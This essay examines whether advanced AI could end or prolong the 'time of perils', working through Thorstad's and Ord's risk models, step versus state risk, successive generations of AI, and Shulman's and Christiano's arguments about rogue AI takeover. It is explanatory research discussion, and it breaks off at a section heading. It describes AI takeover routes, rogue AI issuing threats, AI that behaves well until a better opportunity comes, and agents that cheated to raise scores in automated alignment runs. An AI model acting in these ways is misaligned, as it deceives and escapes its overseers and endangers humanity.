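# Whether advanced AI could end the time of perils or prolong it

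## What is the time of perils, and what would AI have to do to end it?

The time of perils is a supposed period of history in which humanity is far more likely to destroy itself, or wreck its own future, than it will be afterwards. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and then, almost at once, building devices that could alter a world. Some of them agree on limits and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. According to the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is in such a period now, and the risk will fall to a very low level if we survive it.

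The danger in the time of perils is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even with billions of people living under it, but a war that killed half the world and left survivors able to rebuild would not. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe, usually stated per century, and post-peril risk is the existential risk per century after the time of perils ends. If post-peril risk is low and stays low for a very long time, humanity has reached existential security. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), compares this hypothetical state to having put out the fires and made sure that fire no longer poses a real threat.

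The value of lowering existential risk today depends heavily on whether risk will fall in later centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad shows why in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), using a model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, every century has the same value $v$ and the same existential risk $r$, and a catastrophe ends everything. The expected value of the future is then $v(1-r)/r$, which equals the value of four centuries at a risk of 20% and almost a thousand at 0.1%. If somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the gain is exactly $fv$, whatever the initial risk. Halving the risk adds half a century's worth of value whether it starts at 20% or 2%, because people who survive a century with a 20% risk face the same risk in every century that follows.

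Anyone who believes that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable has to expect the risk to fall later. Thorstad, the best-known critic of the time of perils hypothesis, doubts that it will. Pessimists think risk is high because humanity has acquired new means of destruction. Future technology will presumably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise unless something brings the new technologies under control. Thorstad considers whether growing wisdom, growing wealth (richer societies might spend more on safety) or the settlement of other planets could lower the risk, and finds each too weak or too slow.

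Artificial intelligence is missing from that list. Thorstad explains the omission in a footnote to a later version of the argument, *High risk, low reward*. Thorstad accepts there that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, an idea credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But Thorstad says a reply would depend on conceptual and empirical questions about AI that are hard to address in one paper. In an online answer to a reader, Thorstad also asked people to take the question as left open. This is a reasonable way to keep a paper short, but it means that the best-known attack on the hypothesis left the strongest argument for it largely unanswered, and that somebody could accept the whole paper and still think AI will end the time of perils.

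### What people expect from AI

Aligned AI reliably pursues what its designers or principals (the people it acts for) intend, even if their intentions are bad. A system that faithfully helps a tyrant is aligned in this sense. Rogue AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists correction. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Most of the hopes and fears about the time of perils concern superintelligence or systems close to it.

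The hopeful view is that AI will end the time of perils. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry reproduces a short version of this view by the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks it quite likely that existential risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Two of his seven reasons are about AI. Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The other five are benefits of advanced technology in general, such as cheap detection and sterilisation against biological threats, or space colonies that would survive a disaster on Earth. People might get those without AI, though perhaps much later.

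A cruder form of the idea appears in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, breaks the participants' arguments into chains of reasoning. In six of these chains, five speakers argue roughly that humanity faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, that advanced AI could identify and neutralise such threats, and that it will therefore solve them. This reasoning moves from what AI could do to what it will do, and leaves out who would direct it and whether other people would use similar systems to attack.

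Other people expect AI to prolong the perils. They think the danger would continue even if the first superintelligence turned out well, because there would be later systems and other owners. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord describes four dangers: an AI takeover, a seizure of power by people who control AI, bioweapons made with AI's help, and a gradual shift in which AI systems earn a growing share of the world's money and then hold a growing share of its power. The second and third could happen without a rogue AI. Ord does not know which danger is greatest, and warns that some attempts to solve one make others worse.

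An intermediate view is that AI is a one-time danger, and that getting through it would leave other risks unchanged. Its defenders treat the arrival of superintelligence as a step risk, which comes from making a transition and ends when the transition is complete, as with crossing a flooded river. A state risk, such as living on a flood plain, builds up for as long as some condition lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes state risk in its model of losing control of AI, with danger accumulating each month that an AI system of a given capability exists. But in the same model, safety knowledge gained now continues to protect people against later, stronger systems, so the danger from AI need not last forever. If it does fade, pandemics and wars could remain about as likely as before.

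Post-peril risk is roughly the sum of the risk that AI itself still poses ($a$) and the risk from everything else ($b$). These views differ on what happens to each. People who think AI ends the perils expect both to become tiny. If AI is a danger that passes once, $a$ becomes tiny and $b$ stays about the same. If AI prolongs the perils, $a$ stays large and $b$ may grow, for instance because AI makes it easier to design a pathogen.

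### How far risk would have to fall

How tiny is tiny enough? Thorstad extends the simple model to give an answer. Risk stays at $r$ for $N$ centuries and then drops to a post-peril level $r_l$. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is now worth

$$fv\,[1-(1-r)^N] \;+\; f\,r\,(1-r)^{N-1}\,V_{safe}, \qquad V_{safe} = v(1-r_l)/r_l$$

The first term is the gain during the perilous centuries, and it can never exceed the value of one century. A large gain therefore has to come from the second term, which multiplies $V_{safe}$, the value of a future at the low level of risk, by the extra chance of getting there. For this term to be large, the perilous period has to be short, because the factor $(1-r)^{N-1}$ shrinks exponentially as the period gets longer. Post-peril risk, $r_l$, also has to be very low, because $V_{safe}$ is worth roughly $1/r_l$ centuries.

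Thorstad calculates this for a risk of 20% per century during the perilous period and an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the period lasts two centuries, the multiplier on $V_{safe}$ is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.016. The table below gives the resulting values and the chance of surviving a further million years at each level of risk.

| Post-peril risk per century | Average wait for a catastrophe | Value of the cut, in centuries | Chance of surviving a million years |
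|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 years | 1.6 | effectively nil |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 16 | about 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 160 | about 37% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 100 million years | about 16,000 | about 99% |

The values in the top three rows are Thorstad's and the last comes from the same formula. (The running text of the draft attaches the figure of 160 centuries to a post-peril risk of 0.1%. That is a slip: the formula gives 16, as does Thorstad's own table.)

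The survival column gives the chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries. At a constant risk of $r_l$ per century, that chance is $(1-r_l)^{10{,}000}$, which is very close to $e^{-10{,}000\,r_l}$. A risk of one in a thousand per century sounds safe and is far below most current estimates, yet it leaves a civilisation almost no chance of lasting a million years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies the same arithmetic to AI over much shorter spans. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

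The length of the perilous period matters too. At a post-peril risk of 0.01%, the same cut is worth 160 centuries if the perils last two centuries, 82 if they last five, about 27 if they last ten, and a tenth of a century if they last fifty. *High risk, low reward* illustrates this with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long, happy life is likely afterward, the person should put a lot of effort into surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

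AI is a better candidate than wisdom or space settlement partly because it could come soon. Speaking to the podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026), Ord gave 2038 as the median date for AI systems capable of taking over the world if they wanted to, and would not rule out their arriving within nine months. If such systems end the time of perils, it might be over within a century. But shortening it from two centuries to one would only raise the value in the table from 160 to 200, while a tenfold drop in post-peril risk would multiply the value by ten. So the arguments about AI are mostly about how far risk would fall, and for how long.

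The model assumes that risk stays at $r_l$ forever, which makes it easy to overlook how long the low risk has to last. Suppose instead that risk is one in a million in nearly every century, but 20% in one century out of every thousand. A million years would then include ten centuries at 20%, and the chance of surviving them all would be about 11%, compared with 99% in the table.

The bar is less rigid than the table suggests, because Thorstad's calculation gives every century the same value, and future centuries might hold far more people living far better lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the cut in the top row, at a post-peril risk of 1%, is worth about 160 centuries like our own instead of 1.6. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth over 30,000. Thorstad's claim that it is very hard to see how further modifications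 could yield very high values at a post-peril risk of 1% therefore seems too strong. But growth of this kind would have to continue for a hundred centuries or so, which is a lot to ask. It also wouldn't change the last column, since a civilisation with a 1% risk per century would almost certainly not survive a million years, however much better life became in the meantime.

People don't have to be sure that AI will end the perils to act on the possibility. A one-in-ten chance of a post-peril risk of 0.01% contributes as much expected value as a certainty of 0.1%. Expected value depends heavily on the best case, so even a fairly unlikely route to very low risk can account for most of it.

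With those allowances, we can fairly say that AI has ended the time of perils if it brings existential risk, including the risk from AI itself, down to around 0.01% per century and keeps it there for a very long time. A fall from 20% to 1% would be very welcome, and some people would call it an end to the perils, but it would not be existential security.

### What would remain if AI stopped being dangerous

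Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are the most widely cited set covering the whole range of risks over the next hundred years. They show how much risk would remain if the danger from AI disappeared.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's 2020 estimate | Direction as Ord saw it in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
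| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | not discussed |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 | not discussed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | not discussed |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | mixed |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 | not discussed |

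Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6. The category "other dangers from human activity" includes nanotechnology, dystopian scenarios and radical scientific experiments.

Ord still roughly stands by his estimates. In the 2024 talk, he said that none of the four risks had moved far. The invasion of Ukraine and the likely end of arms control had raised the nuclear risk, and a narrower range of warming forecasts had lowered the climate risk. When 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and runs a podcast, asked in 2025 whether the 1 in 10 for AI had gone up or down, Ord was not sure. He thought it fortunate that language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, but the companies were racing, and he expected them to cut corners to win. By 2026 he was telling Wiblin that the world should have a moratorium on superintelligence, because nobody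 had shown it to be safe or obtained the legitimacy to build it.

Without the top row, the remaining entries add up to 9.0%, or 8.7% if the dangers are independent, since humanity can only go extinct once. So even if AI became perfectly harmless and nothing else changed, a risk of roughly 8 or 9% per century would remain. Lowering a constant risk from 1 in 6 per century to 9% would raise humanity's chance of lasting another thousand years from about 16% to nearly 40%, but a 9% risk is still far too high to end the perils. If 9% were the post-peril risk in Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about a fifth of a century, and the chance of surviving a million years would be practically zero.

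The argument still fails if we allow for Ord's caveat that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, because dividing every remaining entry by three leaves a total of 3%.

Some of the remainder may itself be danger from AI. In the 2020 forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA notes that Ord never states exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It might mean only AI that seizes power against its makers' wishes, or it might also include AI that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to obey, AI that obeys a malicious owner, or military systems that destabilise nuclear strategy. On the narrow reading, solving alignment would remove the 1 in 10 risk but not the risk from misuse of AI, which Ord may have counted elsewhere in his list (under dystopian scenarios, say) or not at all. AI also affects the risk from engineered pandemics in the second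 row. Ord expects language models to increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen unless developers remove that ability.

To end the time of perils, AI would therefore have to stop being a danger itself and also reduce the other risks, most of all engineered pandemics and the risks classed as "unforeseen". Cutting every other risk tenfold would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would still leave about 0.9% per century, the top row of the survival table. A hundredfold cut would leave 0.09% and a thousandfold cut 0.009%, so meeting the standard would take close to a thousandfold cut. For engineered pandemics alone, getting from 1 in 30 to 1 in 10,000 would take a cut of more than three hundredfold.

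At that level, even the smallest risks on the list matter. Ord estimates the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events at 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) per century. A civilisation that removed every other danger but did nothing about natural risks would have roughly a 37% chance of lasting a million years. To reach the bottom row of the table, it would also need to cut natural risk to about a hundredth of its current level.

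## Does the danger from AI pass once or persist?

AI can end the time of perils only if it stops being a peril itself. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century would have to fall to something like 1 in 10,000 per century and stay there. Many people expect this because they see the creation of superintelligence as a one-time event, which humanity either gets right, ending the danger, or gets wrong, with no second try.

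The distinction between step risk and state risk, which Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made well known, matters for timing. A state risk grows with every year of exposure, so people have a reason to get past it as soon as they can. The size of a step risk doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no general presumption for hurrying or for waiting, as the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out.

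Some inventions create a lasting danger. Physicists first built the atomic bomb in 1945, and the risk of nuclear war has continued ever since.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligence is different because cumulative risk jumps when the first one appears and then stops rising. After that point, either a catastrophe has happened or the superintelligence prevents all later ones. McAleese thinks this follows from the definitions, since an aligned superintelligence is not itself a danger and any superintelligence is powerful enough to remove the other dangers.

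The definitions don't establish that. An AI that faithfully serves bad people is still aligned, and one that can remove a danger may not do so. The definitions also cover only one system, not its successors or the systems that other people build. McAleese describes a case where the danger would persist. If computers became so cheap and powerful that anybody could create a superintelligence at home, state risk could be very high. McAleese responds that the first aligned superintelligence might become a singleton (a single agency at the top of the world order, able to prevent threats to its supremacy). So the claim that AI is a step seems to depend on somebody, or something, policing all later AI.

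### The price of waiting

If superintelligence is a step risk, faced only once, each year of delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment but exposes humanity to another year of other dangers. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research might lower that by one percentage point. McAleese compares this with Ord's figures for natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics, which add up to a state risk of about 0.003% a year, some 300 times smaller than the gain from research. If those were the only other dangers, waiting a thousand years would add about 3% in risk.

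Other new technologies make the comparison closer. Engineered pandemics and Ord's two catch-all categories of man-made danger come to about 8% over the century, nearly as much as the 10% for AI, and McAleese treats these as steps too. The best argument for hurrying is that humanity has to face the AI transition anyway, and if aligned superintelligence comes first, it can help with the others. McAleese would rather change the order by slowing the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development.

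Even so, McAleese's estimates support some delay. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% risk is about 0.08 percentage points a year, so a year's delay would do net harm only if alignment research were less than a twelfth as productive as McAleese guesses. The shakiest assumption is that research reduces AI risk by a steady point a year, since going from 2% to 1% is probably much harder than going from 50% to 49%. If each year of research instead removes 2% of the remaining risk, the first year still reduces it by a full point, but later reductions shrink, and after about 120 years they are smaller than the risk added by waiting another year. Diminishing returns therefore rule out a thousand-year delay but not a ten-year one.

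These sums leave out what people lose by waiting. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) suggests that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. But his analysis there is about what would be best for people who already exist. Someone who also cares about the next million years has much more to lose from a catastrophe, and so has more reason to wait.

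AI may carry both kinds of risk at once. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan models the period between AI that can fully automate programming and AI that outdoes the best human experts at nearly everything. The hazard of losing control, per month, is

$$\lambda = [\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\,]\,e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the best model, $\dot{F}$ is how fast it is rising, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. The state hazard, $h(F)$, comes from having such a capable model in operation. The step hazard, $k(F)\dot{F}$, comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Halving the pace of progress halves the step hazard per month but doubles the months needed to reach a given capability, so the total step hazard stays the same. The total state hazard rises because dangerous models are in operation for longer. Slowing down therefore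 reduces the total hazard only if safety knowledge grows in the meantime.

Gan works out when a short pause is worthwhile. Each month of pause lowers cumulative hazard by $mA - w$, where $m$ is the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, $A$ is the hazard still ahead, and $w$ is the monthly hazard during a pause. Gan's numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimated a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed (a cumulative hazard of 1.39). At the start, $m$ is 0.086 and $w$ is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.12 of the 1.39. By month 16 of an 18-month climb, pausing raises cumulative hazard, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard is left to prevent.

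If safety research achieved nothing, capping the share of computing power that goes into development would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%. A year's pause at the start would still lower it by about five points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory passes through the most dangerous levels faster when work resumes. Gan takes a caveat from *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner, which also separates the two kinds of risk. If danger rises more than in proportion to speed, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit. All these figures depend on the forecasters' judgements, including the value of $m$, which Gan chose so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

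### One step or twenty

In the main version of the model, the hazard stops at the end of the climb. Gan justifies this by arguing that AI that surpasses human experts, and remains under control, can help to align its successors. At the end of the full-speed climb, operating the final model carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month. If that hazard continued, and research kept removing 8.3% of what remained each month, the future hazard would total 0.6/0.086, or about 7, and humanity would have roughly one chance in a thousand of surviving it. Gan does try versions in which the danger continues, but rescales the hazards to keep the overall chance of catastrophe at 75%, so this effect doesn't appear in the results. In those versions, delay late in the climb becomes more valuable, because what researchers learn then also reduces the later danger.

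There are good reasons to doubt that aligning the first superintelligence would alone end the danger. Developers would presumably keep replacing each system with a more capable one. Each might need to be aligned again, since a method that works on one generation may fail on another that understands the method better than its inventors do.

If the $n$th generation has a risk $r_n$ of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is $(1-r_1)(1-r_2)(1-r_3)\cdots$. With a constant risk of 5%, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 generations is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the risk starts at 5% and halves each time, the total risk is about 10%, however many generations follow. The table adds two cases in between.

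| How the risk changes after a first generation at 5% | Catastrophe within 20 generations | Catastrophe within 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 64% | practically certain |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 36% | 40% |
| 5% divided by the generation's number (5%, 2.5%, 1.7% and so on) | 17% | 31% |
| Halves each time | 10% | 10% |

If the risk of catastrophe is 5% in the first generation, 5%/2 in the second, 5%/3 in the third, and so on, it approaches zero, but a catastrophe is still certain in the long run because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Avoiding catastrophe forever is possible only if the risk falls fast enough that its sum over all generations is finite.

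The risk from each new generation of AI also has to fall a long way. If a new generation arrives every year, keeping the total risk from AI to 0.01% per century means keeping the risk from each generation to about one in a million. Starting from 5% per generation, meeting the 0.01% limit takes about sixteen halvings, or about nineteen if a new generation arrives every month.

The cumulative risk from successive generations of AI could be lower if AI reaches a level beyond which there is little left to gain. Developers would then stop replacing it, and the remaining danger would come from the systems already running, whose goals might drift over long periods.

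The risks from successive generations of AI may not be independent. If they were, a 5% risk from each generation would add up to a 64% risk over 20 generations. But much of the 5% may be doubt about whether the general method of alignment works. Suppose there is an even chance that the method is sound and carries no risk, and an even chance that it is unsound and carries a 10% risk each time. The first generation's risk is still 5%, but the total over 20 generations is 44%. Surviving all 20 would be good evidence that the method was sound, and would lower the estimated risk from the next generation to about 1%. This reasoning breaks down if unsound methods fail late. An AI that behaves well while it waits for a better opportunity leaves the same record as an aligned one, so surviving many generations of it would prove little.

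### Can each generation align the next?

The best reason to expect the risk to shrink quickly is that aligned AI could align its successors. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. His milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that people can safely use for alignment research and that does it at least as well as the top human experts. Anyone who reaches that point can do at least as well as human researchers would have done alone, and much faster. Each generation of AI would then have more capable researchers working on its alignment than the one before.

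But the problem gets harder too. In Gan's notation, the hazard from operating the best model falls only if $S$ grows faster than the logarithm of $h(F)$. In the full-speed scenario, $S$ grows far too slowly. Over the climb, the unprotected danger of the best model rises about 1,200-fold, while safety knowledge reduces it less than fivefold. Safety knowledge may also go out of date. If half of what researchers learn no longer applies at the end of the climb, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 44 percentage points instead of 60. So the argument from successors works only if AI makes safety research much more productive than it is in this scenario and the results carry over to stronger systems.

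There is now some evidence that AI could help make AI safer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* in August 2026. In this study, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, in small models. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours to develop their own methods, did worse. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the humans closed 20%. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't improve their results.

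Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), studied a problem closer to succession. They asked agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, roughly the problem each generation of AI would face when aligning the next. Here too, the agents outperformed human researchers.

Both studies are encouraging for any part of alignment where progress can be scored, because the agents could try an idea, see whether the score improved and try again. Choosing which research to do is harder to score. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which one in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced human and 50% for chance. With only 92 pairs, the model's result is slightly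 less than two standard errors above chance. Matching the preferences of today's experts isn't the same as being right, and an AI with better judgement than theirs would be marked wrong where it disagreed with them. Still, this result gives no reason to put AI in charge of deciding what the next generation needs.

People also find it hard to check what the agents have done. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read them often came away with the wrong impression. Some agents cheated blatantly when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when they would.

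One plan is for AI agents to build a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for each successive generation of AI, with people handing over the main responsibility once agents outperform humans at every relevant task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this plan could go badly wrong without any cheating or sabotage, because agents that share weights, training and data make correlated errors. Suppose ten studies each have an even chance of missing a certain flaw. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it about once in a thousand times, but if their errors are perfectly correlated, all ten miss it half the time. A researcher who wrongly assumes independence would then underestimate the chance that all ten miss the flaw by a factor of about five hundred. Human researchers share biases too, but in a chain of generations each AI would learn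 from the work of the last, so a blind spot could pass down the whole line.

A successor will also meet situations that its trainers could not set up in advance, so it matters whether good behaviour carries over from training to unfamiliar cases. The agents' best methods in the August study carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had not used, but a model a few times larger is still far from a superintelligence. Training might also improve behaviour only in cases that resemble the training, and tests built from similar cases would not reveal this.

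These results suggest that the risk from each generation of AI has two parts. AI is getting good at reducing the failures that people can measure, so the risk from those could plausibly halve with each generation. The risk from failures that nobody knows how to measure may hardly shrink at all. Suppose that 4 percentage points of the initial 5% risk come from measurable failures and halve with every generation, while the other point stays constant. The total risk is then about 25% over 20 generations and 66% over 100. After the first few generations, nearly all the risk comes from failures that nobody can measure, so further progress on the measurable ones makes almost no difference.

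### Lingering risk

Even if alignment becomes easy, AI might remain dangerous, as nuclear weapons have. An aligned system could later become misaligned, or somebody could steal or manipulate it. People would therefore have to guard powerful AI for as long as it existed, which would make it a state risk. Guarding it could also get harder, because technology tends to become cheaper and reach more people. A safety record that is acceptable with ten laboratories handling deadly pathogens may not be acceptable with a hundred, and the same goes for organisations running superintelligence.

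Some people who make this argument claim that the present can't be more than about ten times as dangerous as the long-run average. They conclude that existential risk will settle at around 1% per century and that humanity can expect roughly another 8,000 years. The limit of ten is hard to defend. Nearly all existential risk before the twentieth century was natural, so on Ord's figures the present is already more than a thousand times as dangerous as most of human history. If risk could rise that much, it could in principle fall by as much.

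If people can misuse AI and safeguards fail at a constant rate, however small, the risk builds up indefinitely. Anyone who thinks AI will end the time of perils therefore has to explain why the failure rate would keep falling. The usual explanation is that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, can do some of the guarding itself. Aligned systems could watch for theft and tampering and stop other people's rogue AI, and they would improve with the technology. But attackers would have better AI too.

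## Could rogue AI still take over once aligned AI is widespread?

Attackers would have better AI too, but they might have very little of it compared with defenders. Carl Shulman's case for lasting safety depends on this difference. In comments on a 2022 EA Forum post, he argued that a rogue AI could grow explosively only while the world still has room for such growth, and that aligned AI would use up that room.

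### Filling the room

Shulman thinks the Solar System could support trillions of AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which can do roughly whatever a human mind can) for every person alive today. A rough calculation makes this plausible. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a figure mentioned in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. If machines could match that efficiency, which today's chips don't, the world's current electricity supply could power about 20 AGIs per person. The sunlight reaching Earth could power about a million per person, and a trillion per person would need about 0.04% of the Sun's output.

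While most of that energy is unused, a small group that grows quickly can overtake everyone else. Suppose that most AI systems, and the robots that build more of them, double in number every year, while a rogue group starts with a millionth of the total and doubles every six months. The rogue group would catch up after about 20 years.

If aligned AI goes through the explosion first and ends up using nearly all the available energy and materials, a rogue AI that appears afterwards would have no "free energy" to grow on, as Shulman puts it. It could expand only by taking resources that others already own and guard, or by earning them against competitors at least as capable as itself. Aligned systems would vastly outnumber it, it would have no special advantage over them, and abundant AI police would be well placed to detect it or to stop anyone from creating it. Shulman points out that states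 already have fairly strong monopolies on force. If people could trust all military equipment, and the AI and robots that support it, states would have plenty of capacity left to block terrorism with weapons of mass destruction.

If this is right, people don't have to align every later system perfectly, because the police could deal with one that turned out to be misaligned. But the argument covers only rogue systems that appear alongside aligned defenders, not a world in which owners replace the defenders themselves with a misaligned generation. Owners could reduce that risk by replacing a small share at a time while the older systems monitor the new ones, though this wouldn't expose systems that misbehave only once they are numerous.

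A rogue group that reached another star first could repeat the explosive growth there, so over very long periods aligned systems would also have to settle the nearby stars or stop rogue ships from leaving the Solar System.

### How often the defence could fail

Shulman made the argument about room in answer to a reader who doubted that aligned AI could fend off misaligned AI from bad actors very consistently, say more than 99.9% of the time. The reader thought the extinction risk from this alone could be 1 to 5% per century. Elsewhere in the thread, when somebody asked how high the risk would be in the stable world Shulman expects, the answer was about one in a million per century, roughly as likely as meeting an alien civilisation. (Shulman set aside divine intervention and the possibility that we live in a simulation that somebody might switch off.)

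These estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 to 50,000, and whether AI ends the time of perils depends on which is closer to the truth. Under the assumptions used earlier for Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000 centuries if post-peril risk is one in a million, but only a third of a century if it is 5%.

Neither side derived its number, but we can work out what each number would require. We count an attempt as serious if it would cause an existential catastrophe unless somebody stopped it. If there are $n$ independent serious attempts per century and each succeeds with probability $q$, the risk per century is $1-(1-q)^n$.

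| Serious attempts per century | Risk if the defence stops 99.9% of them | Success rate per attempt that gives 0.01% per century | Success rate per attempt that gives one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 50 | 5% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |

The reader's range therefore fits a defence that works 99.9% of the time against 10 to 50 serious attempts per century. Shulman's view requires either a defence thousands of times more reliable or a world where hardly anybody gets as far as a serious attempt.

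For widespread aligned AI to prevent a rogue AI takeover, aligned systems must hold most of the resources, and somebody must notice rogue projects early. There must also be no attack that needs few resources but can defeat a much larger defender, and the defenders must not all fail at the same time.

### Keeping up during the growth

Aligned AI would take time to use up the available resources. Going from one AGI per person to a trillion per person takes about 40 doublings, which is 40 years if the number doubles every year and a little over three if it doubles every month. Until then, a rogue AI could still find unused resources, so aligned AI has to grow at least as fast as the rogue AI.

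In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why rogue AI might still take over. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence, meaning influence that people can decide later how to use. For example, if a rogue AI makes money by founding a company, an aligned AI can found a similar company and put the profits in its owner's account. The name comes from game theory, where some proofs rely on one player copying the other's winning strategy.

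Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with the argument that humans could split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving humans with 99% of the total.

Christiano thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation to reason with, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. These seven matter most for a rogue AI with a small share of the world.

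| Where copying fails | What the rogue AI gains | Christiano's view in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build smart AI but can't align it | Building smarter AI serves the rogue's goals and nobody else's | The most important failure |
| Human bodies are fragile | It can threaten a plague or wreck ecosystems that it doesn't need | Storing people and reviving them later would work, but is almost certainly unnecessary |
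| People are open to persuasion | Changing what a person wants changes what that person's AI does | Isolation would protect people, but they may refuse to pay the price |
| Threats pay | With 1% of the resources, it can demand half by threatening to destroy everything | No strong view, but possibly a big deal |
| Some actors don't mind ruin | It can use productive strategies that cautious actors avoid | Probably not a big deal |
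| Some goals are easier to combine | Rogue AIs can merge into an efficient coalition while people argue | Probably not a big problem |
| People care about other things | It can spend everything on future influence | Probably a small, one-time advantage |

If a rogue AI has 1% of resources and puts all of it into gaining influence, while people put in a tenth of their 99%, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence. People could take some of that back, for example by taxing savers.

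Threats are more worrying, because the rogue AI needs only enough resources to make a threat credible, and people who want the world to survive can't make the same threat back. Christiano adds that a large human coalition doesn't have to copy a minority, since it can stop the minority from doing something bad. Shulman's police would have to act before the rogue AI could carry out its threat, because once it can, having 99% of the resources may not help much.

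Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected in the comments that an aligned AI might be bad at copying strategies. If it respects its user's short-term wishes, it also respects the user's mistakes, and users often fail to understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. A rogue AI doesn't have this handicap and could exploit people who do. Christiano replied that the relevant short-term wishes are broad, such as a wish to acquire flexible influence. Dai answered that Christiano had earlier described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment, and suspected that Christiano used a narrow definition when arguing for safety and a broad one when arguing for competitiveness. Christiano then explained that short-term wishes meant what users would want on reflection, even if they couldn't yet work it out themselves.

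An AI aligned with what people would want can compete with a rogue AI, but only by acting on its own judgement of what that is, which people may not be able to check. An owner who insists on understanding every move will fall behind. This gives a rogue AI an advantage even if every aligned system works as its makers intended.

### When aligned AI isn't the majority

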